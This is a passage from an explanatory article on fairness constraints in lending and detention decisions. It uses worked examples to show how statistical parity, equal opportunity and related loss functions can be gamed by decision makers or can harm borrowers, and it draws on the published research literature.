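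When parity is required, Dwork and colleagues suggest instead matching members of the protected group to members of the majority, minimizing the total distance between matched people, and then treating each person like their match. In one version, the lender has no say over how the protected group is treated, so reversed payoffs for that group can't affect the outcome.

If distance is the difference in p, and we ignore the lotteries in the full method, any such matching pairs the group B applicants at p = 0.90 and p = 0.70 with two of the top three in group A, so they get loans if those three do. The third loan could go to the applicant at p = 0.10, because several matchings tie for the smallest total distance and one of them has that result. The method therefore protects the strongest applicants in group B but doesn't guarantee a sensible choice among the rest.

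### When the decision changes who is qualified

The argument so far assumes that the lender's decision does not change an applicant's p. Blandin and Kash drop this assumption in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021), which they revised for journal publication as *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities* (2023). If a decision can change whether someone counts as qualified, a decision maker can manipulate even equal opportunity, which applies only to qualified people.

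Suppose ten people in group B would each repay a loan at 10% interest. The lender approves all ten but charges five of them 30%, and those five default because they can't afford the payments. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy in the usual sense, since the lender has turned five good borrowers into defaulters. Equal opportunity counts only the people who repay, and the other five all got loans, so the lender still scores 100%.

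Blandin and Kash's definition replaces the decision with its consequences. Let W be the individual's welfare and C the cost to the decision maker, with τ the lowest acceptable welfare and ρ the highest acceptable cost. A person is qualified, written Γ = 1, if at least one available decision would give W ≥ τ and C ≤ ρ. *Counterfactual utility equal opportunity* then requires that

P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, A) = P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, B).

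All ten borrowers are qualified under this definition, because a loan at 10% would have been good for them and the lender. Only five got an acceptable result, so group B's rate is 50%.

The matching version of statistical parity drops the condition Γ = 1 and compares the share of each whole group with acceptable welfare. If a repaid loan counts as acceptable and a default or a rejection does not, the lender that chose the worst three applicants in group B also fails this version, because the expected shares are 53% in group A and 16% in group B, although both approval rates are 60%.

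Their worked example concerns decisions to release or detain prisoners. It sorts people into four types by what they would do after each decision.

| Type | If released | If detained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Does not reoffend | Does not reoffend |
| Preventable | Reoffends | Does not reoffend |
| Backlash | Does not reoffend | Reoffends |
| Dangerous | Reoffends | Reoffends |

Ordinary equal opportunity measures the share of people released among everyone who was observed not to reoffend. That group includes detained prisoners of the preventable type, who would have reoffended if released, and leaves out detained prisoners of the backlash type, who reoffended because they were detained. The counterfactual version measures the share released among the safe and backlash types, because releasing them would have harmed nobody.

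In the example, ordinary equal opportunity holds because the rate is 3/5 in both groups. The counterfactual version fails because the rate is 0.692 in the minority and 0.750 in the majority. The following counts reproduce those rates.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not reoffend | 180 | 180 |
| Safe, detained | 40 | 40 |
| Preventable, detained | 80 | 80 |
| Backlash, detained | 40 | 20 |
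| Ordinary equal opportunity | 180/300 = 0.600 | 180/300 = 0.600 |
| Counterfactual version | 180/260 = 0.692 | 180/240 = 0.750 |

With these counts, the whole gap comes from 20 additional minority prisoners who reoffended because they were detained. Blandin and Kash instead attribute the gap to the authorities releasing more preventable prisoners from the minority, but their table shows fewer, 10 out of 90 compared with 80 out of 160 in the majority.

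The mechanism they describe is still real. Suppose the authorities detain another 30 safe prisoners from the minority. Ordinary equal opportunity drops to 150/300, or 50%, which would reveal the change. The authorities can hide it by releasing 50 preventable prisoners, who then reoffend and so no longer count as qualified. This brings the rate back to 60%, or 150/250. The counterfactual rate falls to 150/260, or 58%, and the 50 releases do not raise it.

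This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained prisoner would have done if released, or whether a borrower who defaulted at 30% interest would have repaid at 10%. An inspector has to estimate each person's type from other evidence, such as the outcomes of similar people who received the other decision. Ordinary equal opportunity has a milder form of this problem in lending, because nobody sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

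## A profit-seeking lender under statistical parity

An ordinary lender gains from repaid loans and loses from defaults, so α is positive and β is negative. Statistical parity can lead it to approve people who will probably default, because this may be the cheapest way to equalise the approval rates. This can happen even if the lender has accurate probabilities and, unlike the lender with reversed payoffs, does not want group B to do badly.

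### Why the best rule takes the likeliest repayers in each group

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved what the best rule under parity looks like. They wrote about judges who decide which defendants to detain before trial, but the argument carries over to loans. Detaining someone who has probability p of committing a violent crime is worth p − c, where c is the cost of detention measured in crimes prevented. A lender's gain from approving an applicant, αp + β(1 − p), has the same form:

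(α − β)(p − t), where t = −β/(α − β).

Here t is the lender's ordinary threshold, and α − β is a positive number that is the same for everyone.

The proof first fixes the approval rate at some share s of each group. Suppose the lender approves someone with p = 0.4 and rejects a member of the same group with p = 0.7. Swapping the two decisions leaves both groups' approval rates unchanged and raises the lender's gain by 0.3(α − β). A rule that allows such a pair can't be optimal, so the lender must approve members of each group in order of p, highest first, until it reaches the share s.

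The lender still has to choose s. As s grows, the newly approved people are less and less likely to repay, so each increase adds less to the total gain than the one before, and the gain has a single peak. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that repayment probabilities are spread smoothly, which guarantees a cutoff for every approval rate. When several people have the same p, the lender may need to choose among them by lottery.

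The result is a separate cutoff for each group, with everyone above it approved. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, derive a condition that links the two. If g is each group's share of the population and p is the repayment probability of the last person approved in it, then at the best approval rate

g_A(p_A − t) + g_B(p_B − t) = 0.

The average of the two cutoffs, weighted by group size, is t. If one cutoff is above t, the other must be below it, and the lender loses money on loans to applicants who fall between the lower cutoff and t.

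Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which compares people by percentile within their own group, is not optimal if it adjusts individual attributes, such as income, instead of the final risk score.

### The ten applicants under parity

With α = 1 and β = −1, the lender adds the next-likeliest repayer from each group until the next pair would lose money.

| Loans per group | Gain from the last loan in A | Gain from the last loan in B | Total gain |
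|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 1.9 |

The lender does best with three loans per group, for a total gain of 3.3, compared with 3.7 without the constraint. Half of the difference comes from rejecting the applicant in group A with p = 0.60, and half from approving the one in group B with p = 0.40.

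Within each group, the lender approves the applicants most likely to repay. Yet it approves someone from one group who has a 40% chance of repaying and rejects someone from the other who has a 60% chance. It knows both probabilities and would reverse both decisions if the parity constraint allowed it.

Parity also reverses the gap in equal opportunity. Without the constraint, 92% of the expected repayers in group A and 67% of those in group B get loans. Under parity, the figures are 75% and 83%. The lender can now expect 88% of its borrowers in group A and 67% of those in group B to repay, so the gap in predictive parity grows from 1 percentage point to 21.

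How the lender reaches parity depends on the relative sizes of the two groups, even when the mix of applicants within each group stays the same.

| Group sizes | Approval rate in both | Change in A | Change in B | Lowest p approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more than twice as large as B | 80% | None | Up from 40% | 0.30 |
| In between | 60% | Down from 80% | Up from 40% | 0.40 |
| B more than three times as large as A | 40% | Down from 80% | None | 0.70 |

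When group B is small, it gets the most extra loans and the riskiest ones. Protected groups are often minorities, so the first row may be the most realistic.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how parity would affect violent crime, using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They predicted who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years, then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A single risk threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Under parity, 17% of the detainees were people whom the single threshold would have released, and an equal number of higher-risk people went free. They estimated that released defendants would commit 9% more violent crime under parity than under the single threshold. Because they used arrests to measure crime, any bias in whom the police arrest also affects the estimate.

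Such tradeoffs can arise even when two groups have the same average risk. In a simulated example, one group has more high-risk people despite the equal averages, so a single high threshold detains more of its members.

### What a default does to the borrower

A default hurts the borrower as well as the lender. Liu and colleagues model the effect on borrowers through their credit scores, which rise after a repaid loan and fall after a default. After one round of lending, a group's average score can improve, stagnate or decline, and they call a decline *active harm*.

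In their simulation, a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default takes away 150. The expected change for a borrower is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

so a loan raises the expected score only if p is above 2/3. If we apply these numbers to the five applicants in group B, and the lender always approves the likeliest repayers first, the average changes as follows.

| Loans to group B | Average change in score across the group |
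|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +10.5 |
| 2 | +12 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −16.5 |
| 5 | −42 |

Without the constraint, group B gets two loans and the largest possible improvement in its average score. Under parity with equal-sized groups, it gets three loans, and the expected damage from the third cancels the benefit of the first two. If group A is more than twice as large as group B, group B gets loans at a rate of 80% and its average score falls. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to the disadvantaged group at the other group's unconstrained rate would lower its average score, then parity also lowers that score whenever the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population.

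Parity can also help borrowers. Suppose a default costs the lender 4 instead of 1, which raises its threshold to 0.8, and that group A is twice as large as group B. Without the constraint, only one of the five applicants in group B gets a loan. Under parity, a second applicant, with p = 0.70, also gets one. This loan raises the applicant's expected score by 7.5 points, though the lender expects to lose 0.5 on it. Parity helps here because the lender's threshold excluded some applicants who would benefit from a loan.

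Liu and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only interest. They assume that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score, so an unconstrained bank never lowers a group's average score. The lender in the ten-applicant example, with its threshold of 1/2, is more lenient than the bank they assume.

They tested the model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with a simulated population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, statistical parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and unconstrained lending did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the rules lowered it. A bank that loses more on each default lends less to everybody, so parity gives both groups a lower approval rate.

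The scores are real, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting are assumptions. If a repaid loan added 150 points instead, a loan would help anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, and parity would do less damage. The model also treats a rejection as harmless, although someone who can't borrow may lose a car, a place on a course or a business.

If a regulator has a good model of outcomes, Liu et al. suggest having the bank choose the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on lost profit. In group B this would mean two loans, whatever the rate in group A. Equal opportunity is not a reliable substitute, because Liu et al. find cases in which it helps and parity harms, and cases in which the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can also give the group with the lower approval rate fewer loans than an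 unconstrained lender would, which parity never does.

### Harm in a single round

A constraint can also do immediate harm. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example in which a rule meant to help the disadvantaged group reduces the number of loans that group receives. Each group contains three equally common types of applicant. The bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it breaks even when the probability of repayment is 2/3.

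| Type | p in group A | p in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the bank approves two-thirds of group A and one-third of group B. If everybody values a loan equally, group B is worse off. But the regulator looks at equal opportunity, and by that measure group B is ahead, because every applicant in group B who would repay gets a loan, compared with only 6/7 of those in group A. The bank could close the gap by lending to the third type in group A, but that would be expensive. Rejecting one in seven of the group B applicants who would repay is much cheaper, and it lowers group B's approval rate from 1/3 to 2/7.

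Parity would have avoided this particular harm, but it would not have helped group B either. The bank would have cut group A's approval rate to 1/3 and left group B's unchanged.

Ben-Porat and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between what borrowers value and what the regulator assumes they value. They propose *welfare-equalising* constraints, which make that assumption explicit. The regulator assigns a utility u to a loan for each kind of borrower, and the average of u over all members of a group, counting zero for those rejected, must be the same in both groups. Statistical parity is the special case in which every loan has a utility of 1. In equal opportunity, only loans to borrowers who would repay count, and u is scaled so that each group's maximum average is 1. Other choices of u could give more weight to people who need larger loans.

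They prove that if the regulator's assumed utility correctly identifies which group is worse off, the constraint never lowers that group's welfare. For each group, the bank's profit rises to a peak as the group's welfare increases and then falls. The common welfare level that maximises total profit must lie between the two peaks, so the worse-off group's welfare rises or stays the same. Everyone in that group who would have got a loan without the constraint still gets one.

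The proof assumes that no borrower expects to be worse off with a loan than without one, which explains the apparent contradiction with Liu and colleagues. Ben-Porat and colleagues remark that dropping this assumption would not alter their statements. The ten applicants are a counterexample to that remark if welfare is the expected change in credit score. Before the constraint, group B is worse off than group A, with a lower approval rate and a lower average change in score (12 points compared with 26.25). Parity gives group B one more loan and reduces its average change to zero.

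Equalising the score changes themselves doesn't work well here either. Group B already has its best possible result, 12 points, so the lender has to bring group A down to the same level. The cheapest way is to lend to the applicant in group A with p = 0.30 about 86% of the time, because that applicant will probably default, which would lower the group's average score at a small cost to the lender. Nobody in group B benefits from this. A regulator who worries about harm from default would do better to maximise the worse-off group's welfare than to equalise the two groups' score changes.

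### Effects on the incentive to become creditworthy

So far p has been fixed before the lender decides, but people can become better risks, for example by paying off old debts. Whether they do may depend on the approval rule. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury studied this for hiring in *Will affirmative-action policies eliminate negative stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, workers choose whether to pay for the training that makes them qualified. Employers see only a noisy test result and set a pass mark.

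Training is worthwhile if it raises the chance of passing by enough. It raises that chance very little when the pass mark is so low that nearly everyone passes, or so high that nearly nobody does. Employers who believe few members of group B are qualified, but who have to hire from both groups at the same rate, lower the pass mark for group B. If the lower mark weakens the incentive to train, few members of group B train, and the employers' belief turns out to be correct. Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing equilibrium*.

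The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose people who prepare will repay and the rest will default, and the lender sees a score between 0 and 1. An unprepared applicant scores below a cutoff s with probability s, and a prepared one with probability s². Preparing therefore raises the chance of approval by s − s², which is 25 percentage points for a cutoff of 0.5 but only 9 points for a cutoff of 0.1 or 0.9. A loan is worth 100 to anyone who gets it. Preparing costs less than about 14 for 20% of people and less than about 21 for 80%, and costs are distributed the same way in both groups. Group A is twice as large as the other group, and the lender has α = 1 and β = −1. The following outcome then sustains itself under parity.

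| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who prepare | 80% | 20% |
| Cutoff | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Approval rate | 86% | 86% |
| Value of preparing | 21 | 14 |

Neither the lender nor the applicants have a reason to change, because the lender is maximising profit given who prepares and the applicants are responding sensibly to the cutoffs. A regulator would see equal approval rates, although most borrowers in group B default. But if preparation costs vary smoothly, the same assumptions allow an outcome in which both groups prepare equally and face the same cutoff. Coate and Loury therefore show that parity may fail to remove a stereotype, not that it always preserves one.

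Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, use a more general model of how groups respond. Each person is either qualified or unqualified, and the institution can tell which. If π is the qualified share of a group, the share in the next round is

πf₁ + (1 − π)f₀,

where f₁ is the proportion of qualified people who stay qualified and f₀ is the proportion of unqualified people who become qualified. Both can depend on how many qualified and unqualified members of the group the institution accepted.

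Suppose 70% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified. The institution can satisfy parity by accepting 40% of each group, which means turning away three-sevenths of the qualified people in group A. Mouzannar and colleagues call this *under-acceptance*. It can also accept 70% of each group, including half of the unqualified people in group B, which they call *over-acceptance*. An institution that maximises its immediate utility chooses over-acceptance when

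g_A α + g_B β > 0,

that is, when the gain from qualified people in group A outweighs the loss from unqualified people in group B.

This condition fits the simulation by Liu and colleagues, even though their bank can't identify defaulters in advance. With a white share of 0.82, a Black share of 0.18 and a default that costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the left side is 0.82 − 0.72, or 0.10. The bank over-accepts, and this lowered the Black group's scores. If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the left side is negative, and the bank would cut lending to white applicants instead.

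Mouzannar and colleagues assume that a qualified person is at least as likely to stay qualified as an unqualified person is to become qualified. Under-acceptance then brings the groups to equality in the long run from almost any starting point, but the institution ends up no better off than without the constraint, and possibly worse off, because the population may become less qualified. Over-acceptance doesn't guarantee equality, but if the groups do reach it, the institution is at least as well off in the long run as without the constraint, and the population may be more qualified.

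Whether over-acceptance helps therefore depends on how people respond to it. In American debates about university admissions, the *mismatch hypothesis* is the claim that admitting underqualified students reduces the number who eventually succeed. Mouzannar and colleagues show that the hypothesis is true in their model for some values of f₀ and f₁ and false for others. The model can't show which values are realistic, and it assumes that both groups respond to acceptance rates in the same way.

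### Evidence from American credit records

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (2022) estimated how much it costs to use a lower cutoff for a disadvantaged group. They compared people in lower-income areas (median income below 80% of the surrounding metropolitan area's) with everyone else. Their goal was equal opportunity, not statistical parity, so the results show what happens when a lender moves a group's cutoff, but not how far the lender would have to move it to reach parity.

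The study used a random sample from a national panel of credit records covering 2000 to 2021, excluding people who were already in default. Two models predicted who would avoid falling 90 days behind on any account within two years: a logistic regression, the traditional method for credit scores, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Both were trained on eight quarters of data at a time and tested on later quarters. In the profit simulation, one default cancelled out the profit from four repaid loans.

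With a single cutoff chosen to maximise profit, the XGBoost model approved 90% of the people who would repay and 29% of those who would default. Among people who would repay, it approved 91% of those outside lower-income areas and 85% of those inside them. This gap arose even though the model's inputs did not include where people lived, partly because its predictions were less accurate for people in lower-income areas.

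Meursault and colleagues then lowered the cutoff in lower-income areas until about 91% of repayers there got loans too. They left the other cutoff alone so that no group would have fewer repayers approved. In effect, they chose over-acceptance in advance. Eliminating the gap cost about 0.6% of simulated profit. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost raised it by about 1%, so a lender that made both changes could still earn more than before.

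Statistical parity costs the lender little, but it can also hurt borrowers. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, a guide to the research for general readers, explains that the lower cutoff also raises the share of defaulters in lower-income areas who get loans. A default can lead to aggressive debt collection, a lawsuit and a lower credit score that makes later borrowing harder. The simulated profits don't include these harms.

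Two features of the study limit what it shows about real loans. It infers how people would have handled a new loan from their behaviour on existing accounts, but an additional loan might push some of them into default. It also assumes that everyone gets the same generic loan. Meursault and colleagues add that it is unclear whether US law would permit such separate cutoffs.

### When extra loans help the lender later

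A lender that approves more people in group B loses money now, but some of those people build a good record and come back as better customers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when this later benefit outweighs the loss. In their model, a lender chooses how much weight to give fairness. Applicants' scores then change according to whether they repaid, defaulted or were rejected, and the lender applies the same cutoffs to the new scores.

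A loan to an applicant exactly at the lender's threshold breaks even on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan will be profitable. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. Lending to people at the threshold, or slightly below it, therefore raises later profit whenever repayment improves scores. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when repayment improves scores and the fairness rule never lowers any group's approval rate, giving fairness too little weight, or none, is a mistake even for the lender. Some fairer policy would later do at least as well on both profit and fairness, and better on one of them.

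Parity lacks this guarantee because it can also lower the approval rate of the advantaged group. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's credit data, 88% of applicants were white and a default cost five times what a repaid loan earned. As the weight on equal approval rates grew, the score cutoff for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. The lender lost more profit on white applicants than it gained on Black applicants, and its later loss was lowest with no weight on fairness. The argument from later profits therefore supports lending more to the disadvantaged group, but not equalizing approval rates by lending less to the majority.

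The same paper shows that the choice of loss matters even when two losses lead to the same decisions today. A loss that counts mistakes can lead to the same decisions as one that counts profit, but only the mistake-counting loss penalizes rejecting someone who would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a case in which defaults lowered scores and nothing raised them. As the lender approved more Black applicants, the group became less creditworthy. The profit-based loss never improved, but the mistake-counting loss did, so a lender that judged its policy by accuracy would have mistaken the damage for success. The mistake-counting loss improved because some borrowers were no longer likely to repay after defaulting, so rejecting them the next time was less often a mistake.

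### The case for parity

Parity may still be a good rule overall. Group B's lower repayment probabilities could be the result of earlier exclusion. Before the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, some American lenders used redlining, which denied people in lower-income and minority neighbourhoods the chance to buy homes and build a credit history. If today's gap in p is partly a product of that history, a lender that relies on accurate probabilities will help to prolong the gap. Extra loans might narrow it, but only if enough of the borrowers repay. Mouzannar and colleagues' result about over-acceptance depends on the same condition.

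The probabilities may also be wrong. If lenders charged group B higher interest, for example, its record of defaults partly reflects the cost of its loans. Suppose the group B applicant with an estimated p = 0.40 really has p = 0.60. The third loan to group B then gains 0.2 instead of losing 0.2, and the lender's true expected gain under parity is 3.7, the same as without the constraint, because parity offsets the lender's error. If the lender corrected the estimate, it could approve four people in group A and three in group B for a gain of 3.9. But a regulator can enforce an approval rate without knowing which estimates are wrong.

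Liu and colleagues prove that if a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends too little to that group with or without parity. A larger increase in lending can then still help the group, and parity is less likely to harm it. They conclude that measurement error should be part of the argument for such rules. This argument is weaker when scores are merely noisy, as they seem to be in lower-income areas, because noise hides both good and bad risks.

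Finally, some of the people approved because of parity will repay. In the ten-applicant example, parity raises the expected number of repayers with loans in group B from 1.6 to 2.0 and lowers it in group A from 3.25 to 2.65, so the lender should expect fewer repayers and more defaults from the same six loans. Anyone who defends parity in this case, with every p correct, has to hold that a loan to a repayer matters more in group B than in group A. Even leaving aside the harm from the extra defaults, it has to matter at least one and a half times as much, because the rejected applicant in group A had a 60% chance of repaying and the approved one in group B has a 40% chance.

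## Joint losses that never reward errors within a group

Two of the lenders so far satisfied statistical parity by making three loans in each group. The ordinary lender approved the best three applicants in group B, and the lender with reversed payoffs approved the worst three. *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives a condition on the loss that separates these two lenders. A loss is *monotonic* if it never falls when the lender makes more mistakes within a group while approving the same number of people there.

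The condition applies to more than tables of four payoffs. A *joint loss* assigns one number to all the decisions together, given everyone's group, label and decision. It can penalise differences between groups, which no payoff for a single applicant can do. For example, a joint loss could equal the share of wrong decisions if both groups have the same approval rate, and 1 if they don't. Minimising it amounts to minimising errors under parity. A softer version is a weighted sum of the share of wrong decisions and the gap in approval rates.

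A builder computes a joint loss on past applicants, whose labels record whether they repaid.

### Errors when the number of approvals is fixed

The *group loss*, ℓ, is the share of decisions in a group that are wrong, whether approvals or rejections. For one group, let a be the approval rate and π the share who would repay. FP and FN are the shares of the whole group that the lender wrongly approves and wrongly rejects.

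Every mistake is either a wrong approval or a wrong rejection, and everyone approved is either a defaulter or a repayer whom the lender did not reject. So

ℓ = FP + FN and a = FP + (π − FN).

Adding the two equations gives the first formula below, and subtracting them gives the second:

FP = (ℓ + a − π)/2

FN = (ℓ + π − a)/2

The labels fix π and the profile (the number of approvals in each group) fixes a, so only ℓ can vary, and both kinds of mistake fall when it falls. Among classifiers with the same profile, the most accurate one therefore has both the fewest wrong approvals and the fewest wrong rejections. The trade-off lenders usually face between the two kinds of mistake arises only because they can change how many people they approve.

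Suppose that in group B the applicants with p = 0.90 and p = 0.70 repay and the other three default, so π = 0.4.

| Who gets B's three loans | a | ℓ | FP | FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best three | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Worst three | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The lender that picks the worst three gets all five decisions wrong, with the same approval rate.

### Three equivalent definitions

Dwork and colleagues define monotonicity in three ways and prove that they are equivalent.

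- The joint loss depends only on the profile and the group losses, and with the profile fixed it never falls when a group loss rises.
- Moving an approval from a repayer to a defaulter in the same group never lowers the joint loss.
- If two sets of decisions have the same profile, and one has no more wrong approvals and no more wrong rejections in any group, its joint loss is no higher.

The definitions agree because moving one approval in this way always adds one wrong approval and one wrong rejection, which raises ℓ by 2/n in a group of n people. Any two sets of decisions with the same profile differ only by a series of such moves or their reversals, and by exchanges between people with the same label.

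The formal version of the swap definition also covers swaps between two people who both repay. Swapping their decisions can't lower the loss, and neither can swapping them back, so the loss must stay the same. A monotonic loss therefore doesn't depend on which repayers get loans, so monotonicity can't prevent subset targeting as long as the favoured members of a group repay as often as the people they displace.

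A simpler condition would be that correcting one decision while leaving the others unchanged never raises the loss. Dwork and colleagues reject this condition because it would exclude statistical parity. Suppose the lender makes three loans per group and the rejected applicant in group A with p = 0.60 would have repaid. Approving that applicant corrects a mistake but breaks parity, so a loss that enforces parity rises.

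### The connection with α and β

Dwork and colleagues do not express their condition in terms of payoffs, but the connection takes only a few lines to derive. Compared with rejecting everyone, a lender gains α on each correct approval and β on each wrong one. Its average gain per member of the group is

α(a − FP) + βFP = αa − (α − β)FP.

Substituting the formula for FP gives

αa − (α − β)(a − π)/2 − (α − β)ℓ/2.

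At a fixed profile, only the last term depends on who gets the loans. Each additional unit of group loss therefore lowers utility by (α − β)/2 and raises the lender's loss by the same amount. The lender's loss is monotonic exactly when α is at least β in every group.

For the lender with reversed payoffs, α − β is −2 in group B, so the lender gains 1 per member for each unit of group loss. Picking the worst three members instead of the best three raises ℓ by 0.8. The lender then gains 0.8 for each of the five members, or 4 in total, so its loss is not monotonic.

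A penalty for violating statistical parity depends only on the profile. Adding one changes the loss equally for all decisions with the same profile, so it can't turn a monotonic loss into a non-monotonic one, or the reverse. The same is true of a cap on the number of loans, a quota for each group, or a rule that the lower approval rate be at least 80% of the higher. These can change how many people the lender approves, but not which members of a group it prefers to approve.

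The lender must decide using probabilities of repayment, before the labels are known. Take the earlier exchange between an approved applicant with p = 0.4 and a rejected one with p = 0.7 in the same group, and suppose that their outcomes are independent. The exchange can change the loss only if exactly one of them repays. The probability that only the rejected applicant repays is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the probability that only the approved applicant repays is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the exchange is more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. Under a monotonic loss, approving the applicant who is more likely to repay instead of the other never raises the expected loss, so at least one of the best sets of decisions keeps within-group order.

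Natarajan, Koyejo and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, prove a stricter result for a single group. If a score *rises* whenever more of a fixed number of approved people repay, the best decisions always follow the order of p. Many common scores meet this requirement even though they are not sums of individual payoffs. One is the F-measure, which combines the share of repayers who are approved with the share of approved people who repay.

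### Equalising false-negative rates

The longer 2017 version by Dwork and colleagues lists several joint losses, and only one of them is not monotonic. It penalises differences in the *false-negative rate*, the share of a group's repayers whom the lender rejects. Equal false-negative rates are the same thing as equal opportunity, so this is a natural penalty to choose. For two groups the loss is

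λ × (share of all decisions that are wrong) + (1 − λ) × (gap in false-negative rates).

This example, which is not from the paper, shows what can go wrong. Two groups of ten each have five repayers and five defaulters, and a lender makes five loans in each group. It classifies group A perfectly. It has poorer data on group B, where the best it can do is approve three repayers and two defaulters. The false-negative rate is 0% in group A and 40% in group B.

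Now the lender rejects a repayer in group A and approves a defaulter there instead. This adds two mistakes among 20 decisions, which costs 0.1λ. It also raises group A's false-negative rate to 20%, which narrows the gap and saves 0.2(1 − λ). The exchange lowers the loss if

0.2(1 − λ) > 0.1λ,

that is, if λ is below 2/3.

| Repayers in A replaced by defaulters | Share of decisions wrong | Gap | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 0.8 |
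|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

With λ = 0.5, the lender does best by making two such exchanges, after which group A's decisions are as bad as group B's. The result satisfies all three parity criteria because the lender approves half of each group and 60% of each group's repayers, and 60% of its borrowers in each group repay. But two more borrowers default, two repayers in group A lose their loans, and nobody in group B is better off.

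A λ above 2/3 prevents the exchange in this example, but no λ below 1 prevents it in every population. If group A's repayers make up a share s of all applicants, the exchange lowers the loss whenever λ is below 1/(1 + 2s). This limit is 2/3 in the example, where s is 1/4, and about 0.96 when s is 2%. When the better-served group is small, each exchange changes its false-negative rate a lot but barely affects the overall error rate.

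A lender that can also change its profile can close the gap with two additional mistakes instead of four, by rejecting two repayers in group A without approving anyone in their place. It would approve defaulters in group A only if something else, such as a parity rule or a lending target, fixed the number of loans.

Penalising the higher of the two false-negative rates, instead of the gap between them, restores monotonicity because more mistakes can never lower the higher rate. In the example, that rate stays at 40% when the lender makes the first exchange in group A, so the exchange adds 0.1λ to the loss with no offsetting reduction. Valdrighi and colleagues compare both types of penalty in their lending model, calling the gap version egalitarian and the worst-group version Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.

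### How much weight a gap in error rates can have

A penalty on the gap between group losses behaves better, up to a point. Dwork and colleagues consider the joint loss

(1 − w)(ℓ_A + ℓ_B) + w|ℓ_A − ℓ_B|,

where w is the weight on fairness (they call it λ, but here λ already stands for the weight on accuracy). Their Observation 1 is that this loss is monotonic if and only if w is at most 1/2.

To prove it, suppose group B has the higher group loss. The gap is then ℓ_B − ℓ_A, and collecting terms gives

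(1 − 2w)ℓ_A + ℓ_B.

A mistake in group B always raises the joint loss. A mistake in group A raises it if w is below 1/2, leaves it unchanged if w is 1/2, and lowers it if w is above 1/2. If group A has the higher loss, the same argument applies with the groups swapped, and the two expressions agree when the groups' losses are equal.

In the example with two groups of ten, ℓ_A is 0 and ℓ_B is 0.4. With w = 0.6, raising group A's error rate to 0.4 lowers the joint loss from 0.40 to 0.32. With w = 0.4, the same change raises the joint loss to 0.48. Group size does not affect the limit, because the two group losses count equally regardless of size.

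Dwork and colleagues also write the loss as

2w × max(ℓ_A, ℓ_B) + (1 − 2w)(ℓ_A + ℓ_B).

Only the total matters when w is 0, and only the worse-served group's error rate matters when w is 1/2. Values in between combine the two. Above 1/2, the total has a negative weight, so more mistakes in the better-served group improve the result.

They illustrate this with a teacher who plans a semester's curriculum and wants the minority group to do as well as the majority. The gap in results is a reasonable measure of unfairness, although its causes may go back long before the class began. But if no curriculum can bring the minority group up to the majority's level in a semester, a teacher who minimised this loss with w above 1/2 would deliberately misteach the majority. They argue that a good measure of unfairness may be a poor function to optimise.

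They do not claim that monotonicity is necessary for fairness. Someone who cares most about equal error rates might prefer a lottery to any inequity between groups.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects to equalising error rates by randomising some decisions in the group where the classifier makes fewer errors. The other group's decisions do not change, so it gains nothing from the new classifier, and the randomised group has good reason to prefer the old one. Randomisation also breaks the order within the randomised group, because the people it harms are chosen by chance and need not be the uncertain cases.

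This objection would not persuade someone who values equality for its own sake. But it is stronger for loans than for many other goods, because some of the random mistakes are loans that end in default and harm the borrower.

### Levelling down in practice

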